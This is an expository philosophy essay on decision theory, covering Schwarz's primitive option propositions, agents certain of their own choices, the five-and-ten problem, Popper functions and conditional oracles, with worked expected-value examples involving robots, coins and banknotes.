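Schwarz's own model starts from a way of designing robots. Wires run from the robot's processor to its wheels and arms, and the robot's database contains a label, such as X1 or X2, for each signal the processor can send. The robot chooses between these labels. Choosing X2 normally sends a current down a certain wire, which normally raises the left arm. But X2 is only a tag that connects the robot's reasoning to its motors, and doesn't mean "raise the left arm" or "send a current down the wire".

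Schwarz suggests modelling people in the same way. When your beliefs and desires lead to a choice, they put you in a control state, an inner state that may then cause a movement, a shift of attention or a new commitment. Each control state X has its own tag, X*, which Schwarz calls a primitive option proposition, and you assign a probability to each tag. When you choose X*, you become certain of it, and X comes about. The tags exclude one another, and no ordinary proposition about the world follows from any of them.

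The tags meet both demands. The marksman can have thousands of them, one for each control state, without being able to describe what any of them does to his joints. He can also become certain of the one he chooses, because this doesn't require certainty that his arms work or even that he has arms. A brain in a vat could choose the same tag, so choosing it doesn't receive the spurious bonus that "raise my arms" did.

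Although the tags have no logical connection with ordinary events, they do have probabilistic ones. The expected-value formula therefore applies to them without any change:

EV(X*) = Σ U(O) · P(O given X*)

Let L* be the tag that normally makes the robot move left. Keep the value of moving left at 10, and suppose that spinning its wheels on the spot is worth 0 and straining against a wall is worth −10, because it damages the motor. The robot could instead choose W*, which is certain to make it wait and is worth 6. Before it sees the puddle,

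EV(L*) = 10 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.1 = 7

so it should choose L*. After it sees the puddle,

EV(L*) = 10 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.1 = 4

and it should wait. The expected value of *moving left* is 10 throughout, just as the expected value of going to the film was 10 however likely the bus strike.

The gamble's value of 8 was too high because it was calculated as if staying put were harmless, but in half of the cases where L* leaves the robot in place, the robot strains against a wall. Schwarz points out in a footnote that a tag corresponds to a gamble over a set of results only if the tag makes no further difference to the agent's beliefs once the result is fixed. Otherwise, the agent needs a gamble over more finely divided results, which here are moving, spinning and straining. Herrmann discusses a similar requirement for probabilistic acts and notes that Jeffrey doesn't address it in *The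 Logic of Decision*. Someone who uses tags can calculate the right value without first finding the right division of results.

### Learning what the tags do

The robot can learn by trial and error what tends to follow each tag, and early in its life it might choose tags at random. Because it is certain which tag it has chosen, it can connect that tag with the movement it observes a moment later, and learn that the connection fails near walls. Strictly, it needs a separate tag for each time, so that what followed yesterday's X* can be evidence about what will follow today's X*.

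Schwarz would leave out of the database any beliefs about what *causes* the robot to choose a tag. Jack, for example, can take a bus into town for £2 or a chauffeured limousine for £2,000. He would take the limousine only if he were immensely rich, so taking it would be evidence that he is rich, but that is no reason to take it. To prevent this sort of reasoning, Schwarz suggests that the robot should treat its choices as interventions, with predictable consequences but no predictable causes. This restriction favours causal decision theory, but an evidential theorist could use the tags without it and let X* be evidence about the past.

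Tags also resemble the infallibly performable actions that Pollock looked for and could not find. The agent is certain that it can choose X* and that X* will be true if it does. Pollock's argument that something can always go wrong between a choice and an attempt has less force here, because the tag belongs to the choice itself. If you decide now to go to Paris in the summer, the immediate result is a commitment, and everything that may prevent the trip is a possible consequence.

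### Giving advice about tags

Schwarz anticipates the objection that nobody can simply invent propositions, and is happy to give up the word "proposition". The formula needs only things an agent can assign probabilities to, and these need not all be ways the world could be. In *Newly published*, a blog post about the paper, Schwarz compares this with the problem of what people become certain of when they look at the sky. Schwarz's solution to that problem also adds something other than an ordinary proposition to the agent's probabilities.

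A greater difficulty is that people can't use tags to communicate. Nobody can tell the marksman to choose X4017*. Schwarz replies that we can describe a tag by its expected effects, so that "try to raise your arm" means "choose whichever tag you expect to raise your arm". On this view, "try" refers to an option that only the agent can represent directly, not to a special kind of act that always succeeds.

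Most of the time even this is unnecessary. "Eat a berry from the shrub" is usually a good enough description of your option, because it hardly matters how you pick the berry, and allowing for the chance that you have just become paralysed wouldn't change the advice. When the chance of failure matters more, we can describe the option as deciding to eat the berry. In practice, Schwarz's model gives much the same advice as restricting options to decisions or attempts. But it gives a different account of what "decision" and "attempt" stand for, and it doesn't require an ordinary description to identify each option.

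The model may also fill a gap in Leonard Savage's theory, which treats an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes but doesn't explain which function represents a particular choice, such as picking a berry from the shrub. In simple cases, the agent's beliefs about a tag can determine the function. The agent might believe that choosing the tag would lead to eating a blueberry if the berries are blueberries, to poisoning if they are poisonous, and to nothing much if the agent is a brain in a vat. But the tags can't replace Savage's functions in economics, where theorists define stable preferences over the objects of choice. Preferences over tags aren't stable, because the tag that normally makes you say "yes" is a good one to choose when someone offers you cake and a bad one when someone offers you mud.

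### The need for full control

Tags account for whatever goes wrong *after* a choice. If the robot's battery may be too low to send the signal, for example, the robot can include that possibility among the results of choosing X2. But tags don't account for anything that stops the agent from choosing the tag, such as a demon who strikes before the choice. Schwarz's theory is therefore still restricted to agents with full control over their decisions, which in the model means agents who can bring about every control state for which they have a tag.

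*The Mystery of Agency* defends this limit on practical grounds. A robot doesn't need to plan for being switched off, because it will make no choices then. If it suspects that a demon would stop it from choosing X2, telling it to *try* to choose X2 would only add another layer of options that a demon could interfere with. Schwarz concludes that such a robot has little use for doubts about which tags are available, and that a designer could make it certain that they all are. This is a good reason to build a robot that way, but it doesn't show how a hiker who does have such doubts should weigh the danger, which was Mullen's question about Brenda.

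How much the limit excludes depends partly on the psychology of choice. Unlike Mullen, Schwarz is inclined to think that people with a phobia of spiders *can* will themselves to touch one but have a very strong desire not to. If so, the phobia affects the option's value but not its availability, and the theory still applies to them. Schwarz also requires certainty only about what the agent can choose now. For later choices, the agent need only be certain of what they could choose if they were still alive and able to act. This resembles Mullen's suggestion of setting aside dangers that would rule out every option.

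Two later papers that cite Schwarz's take different approaches. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* (2023), Isaacs and Levinstein argue that agents are not perfectly reliable at identifying their own credences, utilities or available acts. They conclude that a decision theory can base its guidance on facts the agent is in no position to know, and so they reject the assumption behind much of the search for transparent options. Jacob Rosenthal (2023, listed on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for *Objects of Choice*) partly defends defining options by conditionals, for example by saying that something is an option for you if you would do it if you decided to. Schwarz avoids that definition because of well-known objections to it as an account of abilities, but Rosenthal argues that several of them don't apply to options. Even if he is right, Jane would in fact cross the creek if she decided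 to, so with such a definition, the evaluation of her choice must still take account of her doubt.

Replacing actions with tags doesn't remove the problem of the student who is certain that she won't study. If an agent is certain that it won't choose X*, the ratio formula leaves the expected value of X* undefined, no matter how much the agent has learned about what usually follows that tag.

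## Agents that are certain what they will do

The student who is certain that she won't study could open her books at any moment, yet the ratio formula leaves the expected value of studying undefined. Alexander Pruss (2026) argues in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory* that perfectly rational agents have the same problem, because they too are certain what they will do.

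In his example, someone is about to toss a coin, and you will get $5 for heads and $1 for tails. You can leave the coin fair or load it so that the chance of tails rises to 3/4. So

EV(leave it fair) = $5 × 1/2 + $1 × 1/2 = $3

EV(load it) = $5 × 1/4 + $1 × 3/4 = $2

and you should leave it alone. But suppose you are perfectly rational and know it. Then you are certain that you won't load the coin, P(load it) is 0, and the ratio formula no longer gives a probability of heads given that you load it. The $2 disappears, and with it your reason for leaving the coin fair. If you have no reason to choose either way, you might load the coin after all. P(load it) is then above 0, the $2 comes back, and the argument starts again.

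Martin Cooke, commenting on the post, replies that P(load it) = 0 is the answer to the question of what to do, so it shouldn't be an input to the calculation that produces that answer. A model of deliberation due to Brian Skyrms shows how this could work. In the version Joyce (2009) describes in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, the agent repeatedly multiplies its credence in each act by that act's expected value, then divides by the average value of all the acts, weighted by its credences. If you start out evenly divided, your credence that you will load the coin falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 2/2.5 = 0.4, then to about 0.31, and after ten steps it is below 2%. It doesn't reach 0 while you are still deliberating, so the expected value of loading the coin, $2, remains defined throughout.

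### The five-and-ten problem

An agent has a worse problem if it is certain what it will do before it starts to deliberate. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes an agent that is in a deterministic world, knows its own program, and is choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose its model of the world implies that it will certainly take the $5. Taking the $10 then has probability 0, so its value is undefined, and a program that needs a value may use an arbitrary number. If that number is below 5, the agent takes the $5.

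An agent that is certain it will take the $5, and then takes it, will observe no evidence of a mistake, because its prediction came true. Skyrms's procedure doesn't help either, because it updates credences by multiplying them, so a credence of 0 stays at 0. An agent that is certain it will take the $10 likewise has no value for taking the $5, but it loses no money as a result.

Filling the gap with a 0, the score that Pollock gives to an action the agent is certain it cannot try, would be a mistake. If taking neither bill is worth 0, then taking the $5 scores 5 − 0 = 5, and an agent that scored the $10 at 0 would choose the smaller bill every time.

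The reasons for Pollock's zero don't apply here. This agent *can* take the $10, so the policy of taking it if possible leaves the agent with $10. Nor does the value shrink towards 0, as it would if the agent came to doubt that it was *able* to take the bill. If only its credence that it *will* take the bill falls, say to 0.001, the ratio formula gives

P(get $10 given take $10) = 0.001 / 0.001 = 1

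and the value stays at $10 however small the credence becomes. Taking the bill is worth $10, and the difficulty is to find a theory that can say so.

### Leaving room for error

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* calls the agent's mistaken certainty "extremely unstable" because any positive credence that it will take the $10 gives that action the right value. The last calculation therefore suggests limiting the theory to actions of positive probability, in the hope that this excludes nothing that matters. In a second post, *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, Pruss (2026) considers the idea that real agents are imperfect and always have some chance of doing the wrong thing.

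If an agent does sometimes slip, it loses nothing by admitting it. An agent that never slips would have to add some randomness to its behaviour, which has a price. If it takes the wrong bill with probability e, it can expect

$10 × (1 − e) + $5 × e = $10 − $5 × e

so an error rate of 1% costs it 5 cents and an error rate of 0.1% costs half a cent. That seems a small price for avoiding a $5 mistake.

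However, how serious this drawback is depends on how bad the rejected action is. Pruss imagines a choice between a donut and a year of torture. Even a very imperfect person might have no chance of choosing the torture. Its expected value would then be undefined, and it would be unclear why preferring the donut is rational. Pruss isn't sure that this is a good objection. One could reply that the chance is tiny but real, since people mishear questions and press wrong buttons.

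That reply does not help an agent that has to create its own errors. If the donut is worth 1 and the torture −1,000,000, a 1% error rate lowers expected utility by about 10,000. The rate has to be below one in a million for the expected loss to be less than the value of the donut. The agent could make the worst errors the rarest only if it knew which actions were worst before evaluating them.

Pruss's other objection concerns a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good. On its usual interpretation, the theorem implies that, under some independence conditions, a perfectly rational agent can never expect to do worse by choosing with more information. This is false of agents that make mistakes. Suppose that reading a free leaflet would let you make $10.02 instead of $10, but that the extra detail would raise your chance of picking up the $5 by accident from 0 to 1%. With the leaflet, you could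 expect

$10.02 × 0.99 + $5 × 0.01 ≈ $9.97

and you would do better not to read it. So the theorem, read in this way, is about agents that are certain to maximise expected value, and those are the agents that give their rejected actions probability 0. Anyone who limits decision theory to fallible agents has to explain what the theorem tells us about rationality. Pruss thinks one could probably restate it for agents whose errors become rarer and rarer, but would rather not have to.

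*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* uses a limit of this kind for the choice between the bills. Its agent consults an oracle, an idealised device that reports which action gives the agent the better chance of success. When an action has probability 0, the oracle could report anything, so the post accepts only reports that are limits of those it would give if every action had some positive probability. Taking the $10 does better in each of those approximations and therefore in the limit, so the agent always takes it. The post compares this with "trembling hand" equilibrium in game theory, which tests a strategy by supposing that players very occasionally slip. Here the supposed slips give the oracle a way to compare the two actions, although the agent never actually slips.

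### Doing something by mistake and doing it on purpose

These remedies assume that an action done by mistake is good evidence about the same action done on purpose. An invented example shows how that can fail. A robot is sure it will choose the $5 bill, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that a power surge will jerk its arm towards the $10. A surge would also burn out a part that costs $20. Given that the robot takes the $10, there has certainly been a surge, and so

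EV(take the $10) = 10 − 20 = −10

The robot now has a positive probability of taking the $10, and taking it has a well-defined expected value. The robot still leaves the bill on the table, even though deliberately reaching for it wouldn't burn anything out. Making surges rarer doesn't help, because the expected value is −10 whether they happen once in a million choices or once in a billion, and it stays −10 in the limit.

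Hedden found the same fault in evaluating a Sunday at home by what happens to people who oversleep. A randomising device independent of the power supply would provide better evidence, because nothing else would go wrong when it picked the $10. But choosing at random would sometimes leave the robot worse off, and in some cases even random choices would mislead it. For example, a God who punishes only deliberate absence from church would spare someone who stayed at home because a random device selected that option.

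In a comment under the first post, Pruss makes a related point by adding a one-cent bonus to the coin case for being *essentially* perfectly rational, meaning that you cannot choose irrationally. If you are such an agent, you might count on the cent whatever you do, which makes your choices worth $3.01 and $2.01. But anyone who loaded the coin would not be such an agent, so loading it should be worth only $2.00. Either way, the same choice is better. If the bonus is instead $10 for *lacking* this kind of rationality, loading the coin seems to be worth $12, because it would prove that you qualify. But if loading the coin is worth $12, it is the rational choice, so making it doesn't prove that you qualify. Evaluating a choice as something only an irrational agent would do brings in facts about a different agent.

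A defender of the evidential reading might say that deciding to act changes the evidence. *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (Joyce 2007) argues that an agent's beliefs about its immediately available acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that the agent can create evidence strong enough to outweigh earlier correlations. A robot that had just decided to reach for the $10 would know why its arm was moving and wouldn't infer that there had been a surge. This seems right, but it doesn't help the robot in the example, which is certain that it won't decide to take the $10, so the probability of a surge given that it takes the bill *by decision* is again 0 divided by 0.

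### Whether to predict one's own choices

Spohn and Levi would reject the step in the argument about the coin where you become certain that you won't load it. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two theses. The weak thesis is that an agent doesn't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among. The strong thesis is that it assigns them no probabilities at all. Levi accepts both, though his own version of the weak thesis requires only that each option remain a serious possibility for the agent. Spohn defends the strong one. Both philosophers allow that you may predict what you will choose next week, since their thesis concerns only the choice you are making now.

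The weak thesis is hard to reconcile with some ordinary decisions. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) describes someone who is certain that they will adopt a child because their best friend, whom they trust completely, is confident that they will. They haven't yet come to see the reasons as the friend predicts they will, and they still have the decision to make. Hieronymi separates being certain of an outcome from thinking that it doesn't depend on what you decide. The person is certain of the adoption, but it still depends on their decision. If you have a 30% chance of an illness that nothing can prevent, the outcome is uncertain, but you have nothing to decide. On this account, the student can be certain that she won't study while studying remains one of her options, so she still needs a value for it.

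Spohn's simplest argument for the strong thesis, in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), is that probabilities for acts play no role in choice, because you choose the act you like most, "be its probability as it may". Another argument is that the odds at which you would bet on rain show your credence in it, but your willingness to bet on your own act depends on how much you stand to win. In an example from Rabinowicz, you slightly prefer B to A, but would do A for any extra gain above $4. You can pay $10 for a bet that returns $15 if you do A, or $4 for one that returns $6. The odds are the same, but the first bet gains you $5, which is enough for you to take it and do A, while the second gains you only $2, which isn't.

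Levi's argument begins from bets too, and it ends close to Pruss's puzzle. Applied to the coin, the argument of Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, runs as follows:

1. Someone offers you a bet that pays $1 if you leave the coin fair. You now control both whether to bet and what to do with the coin.
2. Leaving the coin fair and buying the bet is at least as good as anything else you could do, at any price up to $1.
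3. If the highest price you would pay measures your credence, you are certain that you will leave the coin fair.
4. By the weak thesis, loading the coin is then not one of your options.
5. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice, so a theory of rational choice never has anything to rule out.

To avoid that conclusion, Levi denies that a deliberating agent has credences about its options that it can use to calculate expected values. He stresses that the argument depends on equating credences with betting rates.

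Critics concentrate on that assumption. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, points out that he is highly confident of falling asleep tonight, but that a million-dollar bet on it would keep him awake. A bet that changes the event it is about cannot measure how likely the event was. Rabinowicz agrees with Spohn and Levi that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rate for its options, but concludes that it may still have credences about them. He describes a bet that would reveal these credences. You commit to either buying or selling the bet at an agreed price, without knowing which, so the commitment gives you no incentive to choose either option. If you are 90% confident that you will leave the coin fair, and you judge commitments by their worst expected result, you will accept a price of 90 cents for a bet that pays $1 if you do, and reject every other price.

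Hájek also denies that rational agents must be certain that they will choose rationally, since their evidence about themselves is rarely that good. Even an agent who is certain of this may not yet have worked out which option is rational. If Levi means an ideal agent that sees the answer at once, then in Hájek's view that agent doesn't deliberate at all. This reply doesn't solve Pruss's puzzle, because the agent in it is perfectly rational and knows it.

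The strong thesis has awkward consequences for other beliefs. If you were 45% confident of heads, then, with p as your credence that you will leave the coin fair,

0.45 = 0.5 × p + 0.25 × (1 − p)

and p would have to be 0.8. So if you may not have a credence about what you will do, you may not have one about how the coin will land. Spohn accepts this for every event that depends on the agent's choice. Hájek finds it hard to believe that while he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, he can have no credence that his wife will be worried, just because she will be worried if and only if he chooses Iraq. He adds that your credences would have to vanish when you began to deliberate and return when you finished, although you had learned nothing that called for either change.

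Several writers reply that credences about one's own acts do have work to do. Rabinowicz suggests that they help an agent decide which options deserve much thought. Joyce gives them a larger role, using an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. You are considering shooting a king. Killing him would be worth 10, missing would be worth −10, and holding your fire 0. Of people like you, 30% have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so that they would miss. The lesion also makes people bolder, so that 70% of those who have it shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Before you consider your own inclinations, shooting is worth

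10 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.3 = 4

But if you become sure that you will shoot, your credence that you have the lesion rises to 0.75 and shooting is worth −5. If you become sure that you won't, your credence falls to 0.125 and shooting is worth 7.5. Joyce holds that you shouldn't act on any of these figures until your beliefs take account of what you are inclined to do. Your beliefs settle when your credence in the lesion is 0.5, and shooting and not shooting are then equally good.

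Levi would probably not accept the example, since he denies that agents face a proper decision problem in similar puzzles, where their choice is evidence about a state they can't affect. Spohn, in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, now grants that you can easily predict an act once you have judged it best, but says that the prediction adds nothing to the judgement. He has never seen a rule that uses the probabilities of acts to determine which act is best. Joyce's requirement is close to such a rule, although the probabilities affect the result only indirectly, through your credence in the lesion.

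### The formula that remains

The strong thesis doesn't rescue the ratio formula, which needs a probability for every act. What makes the theory usable again is a different formula, which Spohn takes from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn:

EV(A) = Σ U(O) · P_A(O)

Here each option A has its own set of probabilities, P_A, which gives the chance of each outcome if the agent takes A. Heads has probability 1/2 in the set for leaving the coin fair and 1/4 in the set for loading it. The values are again $3 and $2, and becoming certain of what it will do does not change them for the agent, because the formula does not include the probability of the act. Levi agrees that theories of this form survive his argument. Savage's theory is a special case in which the states of the world have the same probabilities whatever the agent does.

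One can use this formula without believing the strong thesis. Rabinowicz notes that an agent may have credences about outcomes given each act but none about the acts themselves. An agent that also has credences about its acts can leave them out of the calculation.

The formula gives up some of the classical theory's foundations. Savage showed how to derive an agent's utilities and a single set of probabilities from its preferences. Spohn considers this a remarkable feat, and thinks deriving a separate set of probabilities for every act would be harder still. Fishburn and Michael Balch did it only by using probabilities supplied from outside. Spohn isn't much troubled by this, because he doubts that such derivations are the only way to justify talk of probabilities and utilities.

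A more practical worry is that the formula puts no limits on the separate probabilities. An agent that gave heads a probability of 0.9 if it loaded the coin would value loading it at $4.60 and load it, and it would be applying the formula correctly. Likewise, an agent convinced that the $10 bill would turn to dust in its hand could keep taking the $5.

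## Ways to evaluate actions of probability zero

Fishburn's formula requires a separate set of probabilities for each option, so an agent that is certain it will take the $5 bill still needs a set for taking the $10 bill. Several methods can supply these probabilities, and different methods can assign the option different values.

The differences are easier to see if the $10 bill might be a forgery. Suppose the agent is again certain that it will take the $5. It is 80% confident that the $10 bill is real, and a fake would be worth nothing. If the agent's choice has nothing to do with whether the bill is real, the sensible figure is surely

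$10 × 0.8 + $0 × 0.2 = $8

and the agent should take the $10 bill.

### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Hájek treats the ratio formula as an analysis of an older idea of conditional probability, which philosophers rely on to explain learning, evidence and choice. Textbooks often present the formula as a definition, which would make it pointless to ask whether it is correct, but an analysis can be wrong. Suppose you roll a die and see that it landed on an odd number. Your credence that it landed on an even number is now 0. The probability that it landed even *given* that it landed even is surely still 1, but the formula gives 0 divided by 0.

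Strict coherence would rule this case out, because it reserves credence 0 for impossibilities. Hájek replies that nobody could then rationally become certain of what they had just observed, and that an omniscient God would be irrational. In another of his cases, the denominator has no value. If someone called Joe tosses a fair coin fairly, the probability of heads is 1/2. You can know this even if you know nothing about Joe and have no credence, not even 0, that he will toss the coin. Hájek concludes that the ratio is only a constraint on conditional probability. When you have both credences and the denominator is above 0, your conditional probability must equal the ratio, but you may also have conditional probabilities when the ratio is undefined.

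Popper functions, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, assign a number directly to each pair of propositions. Koons (2025), in *Popper Functions*, lists six axioms for them. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, uses a shorter list that comes mainly from the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. For any A that the function allows as a condition, the main requirements are:

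1. P(A given A) = 1.
2. If B and C cannot both be true, then P(B or C given A) = P(B given A) + P(C given A).
3. P(B and C given A) = P(B given A and C) × P(C given A).

If A must be true, the third requirement becomes P(B and C) = P(B given C) × P(C). When P(C) is above 0, dividing by it gives the ratio formula. When P(C) is 0, P(B given C) can still have a value, but this equation doesn't determine that value.

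The first requirement is enough to solve the original five-and-ten problem if taking the $10 bill includes ending up with $10. The probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the bill is then 1, even if the agent is certain that it won't take it. But the requirement doesn't fix the probability that the bill is real given that the agent takes it. That probability is 0.8 under one Popper function and 0 or 1 under others. All of these functions are compatible with the agent's being 80% confident that the bill is real and certain that it will take the $5.

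The axioms constrain how the values of probability-zero actions relate to each other. Suppose taking the $10 with the left hand would be worth $8 and taking it with the right hand would be worth $6, and the agent is certain that it will do neither. The value of taking the bill must be an average of the two by the third requirement, so it cannot be $9.

Halpern shows that when there are finitely many possibilities, a Popper function can be represented equivalently as a sequence of sets of probabilities. The first set represents what the agent believes, the second what it would fall back on if it had to give up the first, and so on. To evaluate an act, the agent uses the first set that gives the act a positive probability. An agent with a Popper function therefore values taking the $10 by what it would believe if it discovered that it *had* taken the bill. In the earlier example, only a power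 surge could move the robot's arm towards the $10. If the robot discovered that it was holding the bill, it would conclude that there had been a surge, so it may still value taking the $10 at −$10.

Koons's list also allows conditions so absurd that everything has probability 1 given them, even contradictions. This matters if Pruss is right about agents that *cannot* act irrationally, because the wrong choice is impossible for such an agent. If taking the $10 were a condition of this kind, outcomes worth $10, $5 and $0 would each have probability 1, and the expected-value formula would add them to get $15. A theory that uses Popper functions to evaluate options has to require that no option is such a condition.

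Myrvold defends the standard practice of leaving these probabilities undefined. In one of his examples, someone picks a point at random on the surface of the Earth, treated as a perfect sphere. Given that the point lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles, how likely is it to be nearer to the equator than to a pole? Half of the circle's length is nearer to the equator, which suggests 1/2. But about 71% of the Earth's surface is nearer to the equator, and every point lies on some meridian, which suggests 0.71. Narrowing a strip of constant width down to the circle gives the first answer, and narrowing a wedge between two meridians gives the second. The original probabilities give no reason to prefer either answer, so Myrvold thinks that anyone who wants one has to stipulate it, and should do so openly.

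He makes an exception for cases in which the set-up supplies the answer. Suppose you throw a ball onto a square table with sides one metre long, draw a line through its landing point parallel to the left-hand edge, and throw another ball. If the line is 0.3 metres from that edge, the second ball clearly has a 30% chance of landing to the left of the line, even though the first ball had probability 0 of landing at exactly that distance. Many decision problems are like this. In Pruss's coin example, loading the coin gives tails a probability of 3/4 by stipulation, and someone who is certain not to load it has no reason to discard that information.

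Hájek and Myrvold disagree less about such cases than it may seem. Hájek shows that a conditional probability can have a definite value when the ratio formula gives none, and Myrvold shows that the agent's other credences often don't determine that value. Myrvold's point is the difficult one for decision theory, because a statistician can often rewrite a problem to avoid the undefined probability, but an agent presented with two bills has to compare them.

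### Letting the probability shrink to zero

An agent could instead work out what taking the $10 would be worth if it had a small chance of doing so, and see what happens to that value as the chance shrinks. Let r be the agent's chance of taking the $10 by a slip if the bill is real, and f the chance if it is fake. By the ratio formula,

P(real given take the $10) = 0.8r / (0.8r + 0.2f)

Now let both r and f shrink to 0, so that in the limit the agent is certain to take the $5:

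| How slips depend on the bill | P(real given take the $10) in the limit | Value of taking the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely with a real bill and a fake | 0.8 | $8 |
| Six times as likely with a fake (f = 6r) | 0.4 | $4 |
| Vanish faster with a fake (f = r²) | 1 | $10 |
| Vanish faster with a real bill (r = f²) | 0 | $0 |

In every row, the agent ends up with the same credences about what it will do and about the bill. The value depends on how the slips disappear, which those credences don't specify. For example, slips might be more common with a fake if forgeries are brighter and tend to catch the robot's sensor. An agent that imagined its slips this way would leave the $10 on the table.

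An agent could avoid taking a limit by using infinitesimals, which are numbers above 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. It could give taking the $10 an infinitesimal probability, which would let it use the ratio formula while losing only an infinitesimal expected amount through mistakes. Hájek complains that nobody can say exactly which infinitesimal they mean, because many different number systems contain them and we have no way to single one out. This problem seems less serious in the example of the bills, because the infinitesimal cancels. If the agent gives a probability of 0.8d to taking a real $10 and 0.2d to taking a fake one, where d is infinitesimal, dividing 0.8d by the total probability, d, leaves 0.8. The agent still has to justify choosing 0.8 and 0.2 as the proportions, since it could have chosen any others.

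Halpern shows that using infinitesimal probabilities is close to using a Popper function. In a finite problem, you can combine a sequence of fallback beliefs into a single set of probabilities by multiplying the second set by an infinitesimal, adding it to the first, and adjusting slightly so that the total remains 1. Choosing the relative probabilities of the infinitesimally likely slips therefore amounts to choosing what to believe if you find the $10 in your hand.

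### Bounds on the value

*Two Notions of Best Response*, an online post about game theory, uses the ordinary conditional expected value for any action with positive probability. For actions with probability 0, it sets upper and lower bounds on the value. An action counts as an evidential best response if one could assign infinitesimal probabilities to the probability-0 actions in a way that leaves no other action with a higher value.

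In the forgery example, the agent might slip only when the bill is real or only when it is fake, so the value of taking the $10 could be anywhere from $0 to $10. Taking the $5 is worth exactly $5, so the method counts either choice as a best response. If the bill is certain to be real, taking the $10 is worth exactly $10, and taking the $5 is no longer a best response. The method therefore solves the original problem but gives no advice once there is any doubt about the bill. It is more useful for finding which patterns of behaviour an agent's beliefs could support than for telling the agent what to do.

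The post also gives an example in which rare actions are misleading even though their probability is above 0. A wizard curses you 80% of the time on even-numbered turns and 50% of the time on odd-numbered ones. Eating a toad weakens the curse but is unpleasant. Suppose being cursed is worth 0 and escaping the curse is worth 1, or 0.1 and 0.9 if you have eaten a toad. On even turns, eating the toad is worth 0.26 and not eating it 0.2, so you nearly always eat it. On odd turns both are worth 0.5, and you eat it half the time. But averaged over all the turns on which you take each action, eating the toad is worth 0.34 and not eating it about 0.5. Not eating it looks better only because you do so almost only on odd turns, when the curse is less likely.

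Game theorists have used slips more systematically since the 1970s, when Reinhard Selten developed trembling-hand equilibrium. Suppose a shopkeeper threatens to start a ruinous price war if a rival opens next door. If the rival is certain to stay away, the shopkeeper never has to carry out the threat, so a theory that evaluates only what actually happens gives no reason to reject it. But if players occasionally slip, the rival will sometimes open a shop by mistake, and Selten's test rules out the threat because starting the price war would then hurt the shopkeeper.

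Selten's players slip independently of one another, so one player's slip is no evidence about what the others will do. Assuming that slips are likewise unrelated to whether the $10 is real gives the first row of the table and a value of $8. The evidential test drops this assumption because it is meant to cover cases in which the agent's action is evidence about something else.

### How conditional oracles select the $10

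*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* builds slips into a mathematical model of an agent that reasons about a world that it is part of. The world is a program that contains the agent's program and returns 1 if the agent wins and 0 if the agent loses. In the simplest version, taking the $10 wins and taking the $5 loses. The agent takes whichever bill the oracle reports as more likely to win.

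The oracle's answer determines what the agent does, and what the agent does affects which answers are accurate. A program that tried to find accurate answers by simulating the world would have to simulate itself simulating the world, and so on without end. The post's approach is therefore to look for a probability distribution over oracles that gives accurate answers about a world where the agent consults an oracle drawn from that same distribution.

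Accuracy alone would allow the oracle either to always recommend the $10 or to always recommend the $5. In the second case the agent never takes the $10, so the probability of winning given the $10 is undefined and the oracle can't be wrong about it. The limits described earlier eliminate this case. The post starts from distributions in which every possible oracle has positive probability. Some of these oracles recommend the $10 and others the $5, so the agent takes each bill with positive probability. By the ratio formula, the probability of winning is then 1 given the $10 and 0 given the $5. "The $10" is therefore the only accurate answer about any such world, and the only one that remains in the limit.

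The post proves that a suitable arrangement always exists if there are finitely many programs, each program eventually stops, and the programs send the oracle only a limited range of queries.

One can add the forgery to this model by treating a larger payoff as a higher chance of winning, so that taking the $10 wins 80% of the time and taking the $5 wins 50% of the time. Whether the bill is real doesn't depend on which oracle the agent consults, so the probability that it is real given that the agent takes it is 0.8 in every approximation, and the agent again takes the $10. The model also handles the power surge, because the oracle compares the consequences of the choices the agent's *program* makes, and a surge that moves the arm doesn't make the program choose anything.

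The slips can still cause trouble when other parts of the world react to them. The post leaves open whether its agent can handle the "troll bridge", a problem in which a troll blows up the bridge if someone crosses it only because of a random slip. If crossing deliberately is safe, the results of slips are misleading evidence about it, however rare the slips are.

Choices among more than two actions are also harder. The post splits the agent into a chain of smaller agents, each of which either takes a particular action or passes the choice to the next. It proves that this works for bills of $5, $10 and $15. But according to a correction added to the post, the method sometimes fails, because an early agent may expect a later one to choose badly and so never pass the choice on.

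### The causal formula

Causal decision theory can value taking the $10 without supposing any slips. In the version that Joyce uses,

EV(A) = Σ P(K) · U(A and K)

where each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. For the bills there are two such hypotheses, that taking the $10 would yield $10 and that it would yield nothing. The agent has credence 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, so taking the $10 is worth $8. Its credence that it *will* take the $10 does not appear in the formula, and nothing goes wrong when that credence is 0.

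In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) makes the contrast precise with structural equations, which describe how each variable depends on its causes. For the bills, one equation could determine whether the $10 is real, another what the agent's program chooses, and another what the agent receives given that choice and the state of the bill. To find what would happen if the agent took the $10, one replaces the equation for its choice with "the $10" and leaves the other equations unchanged. Sjölander's own example is a population deciding whether to smoke. The evidential formula averages over those who smoke, so if nobody does, it has nobody to average over. The causal formula averages over what would happen to everyone if they all smoked.

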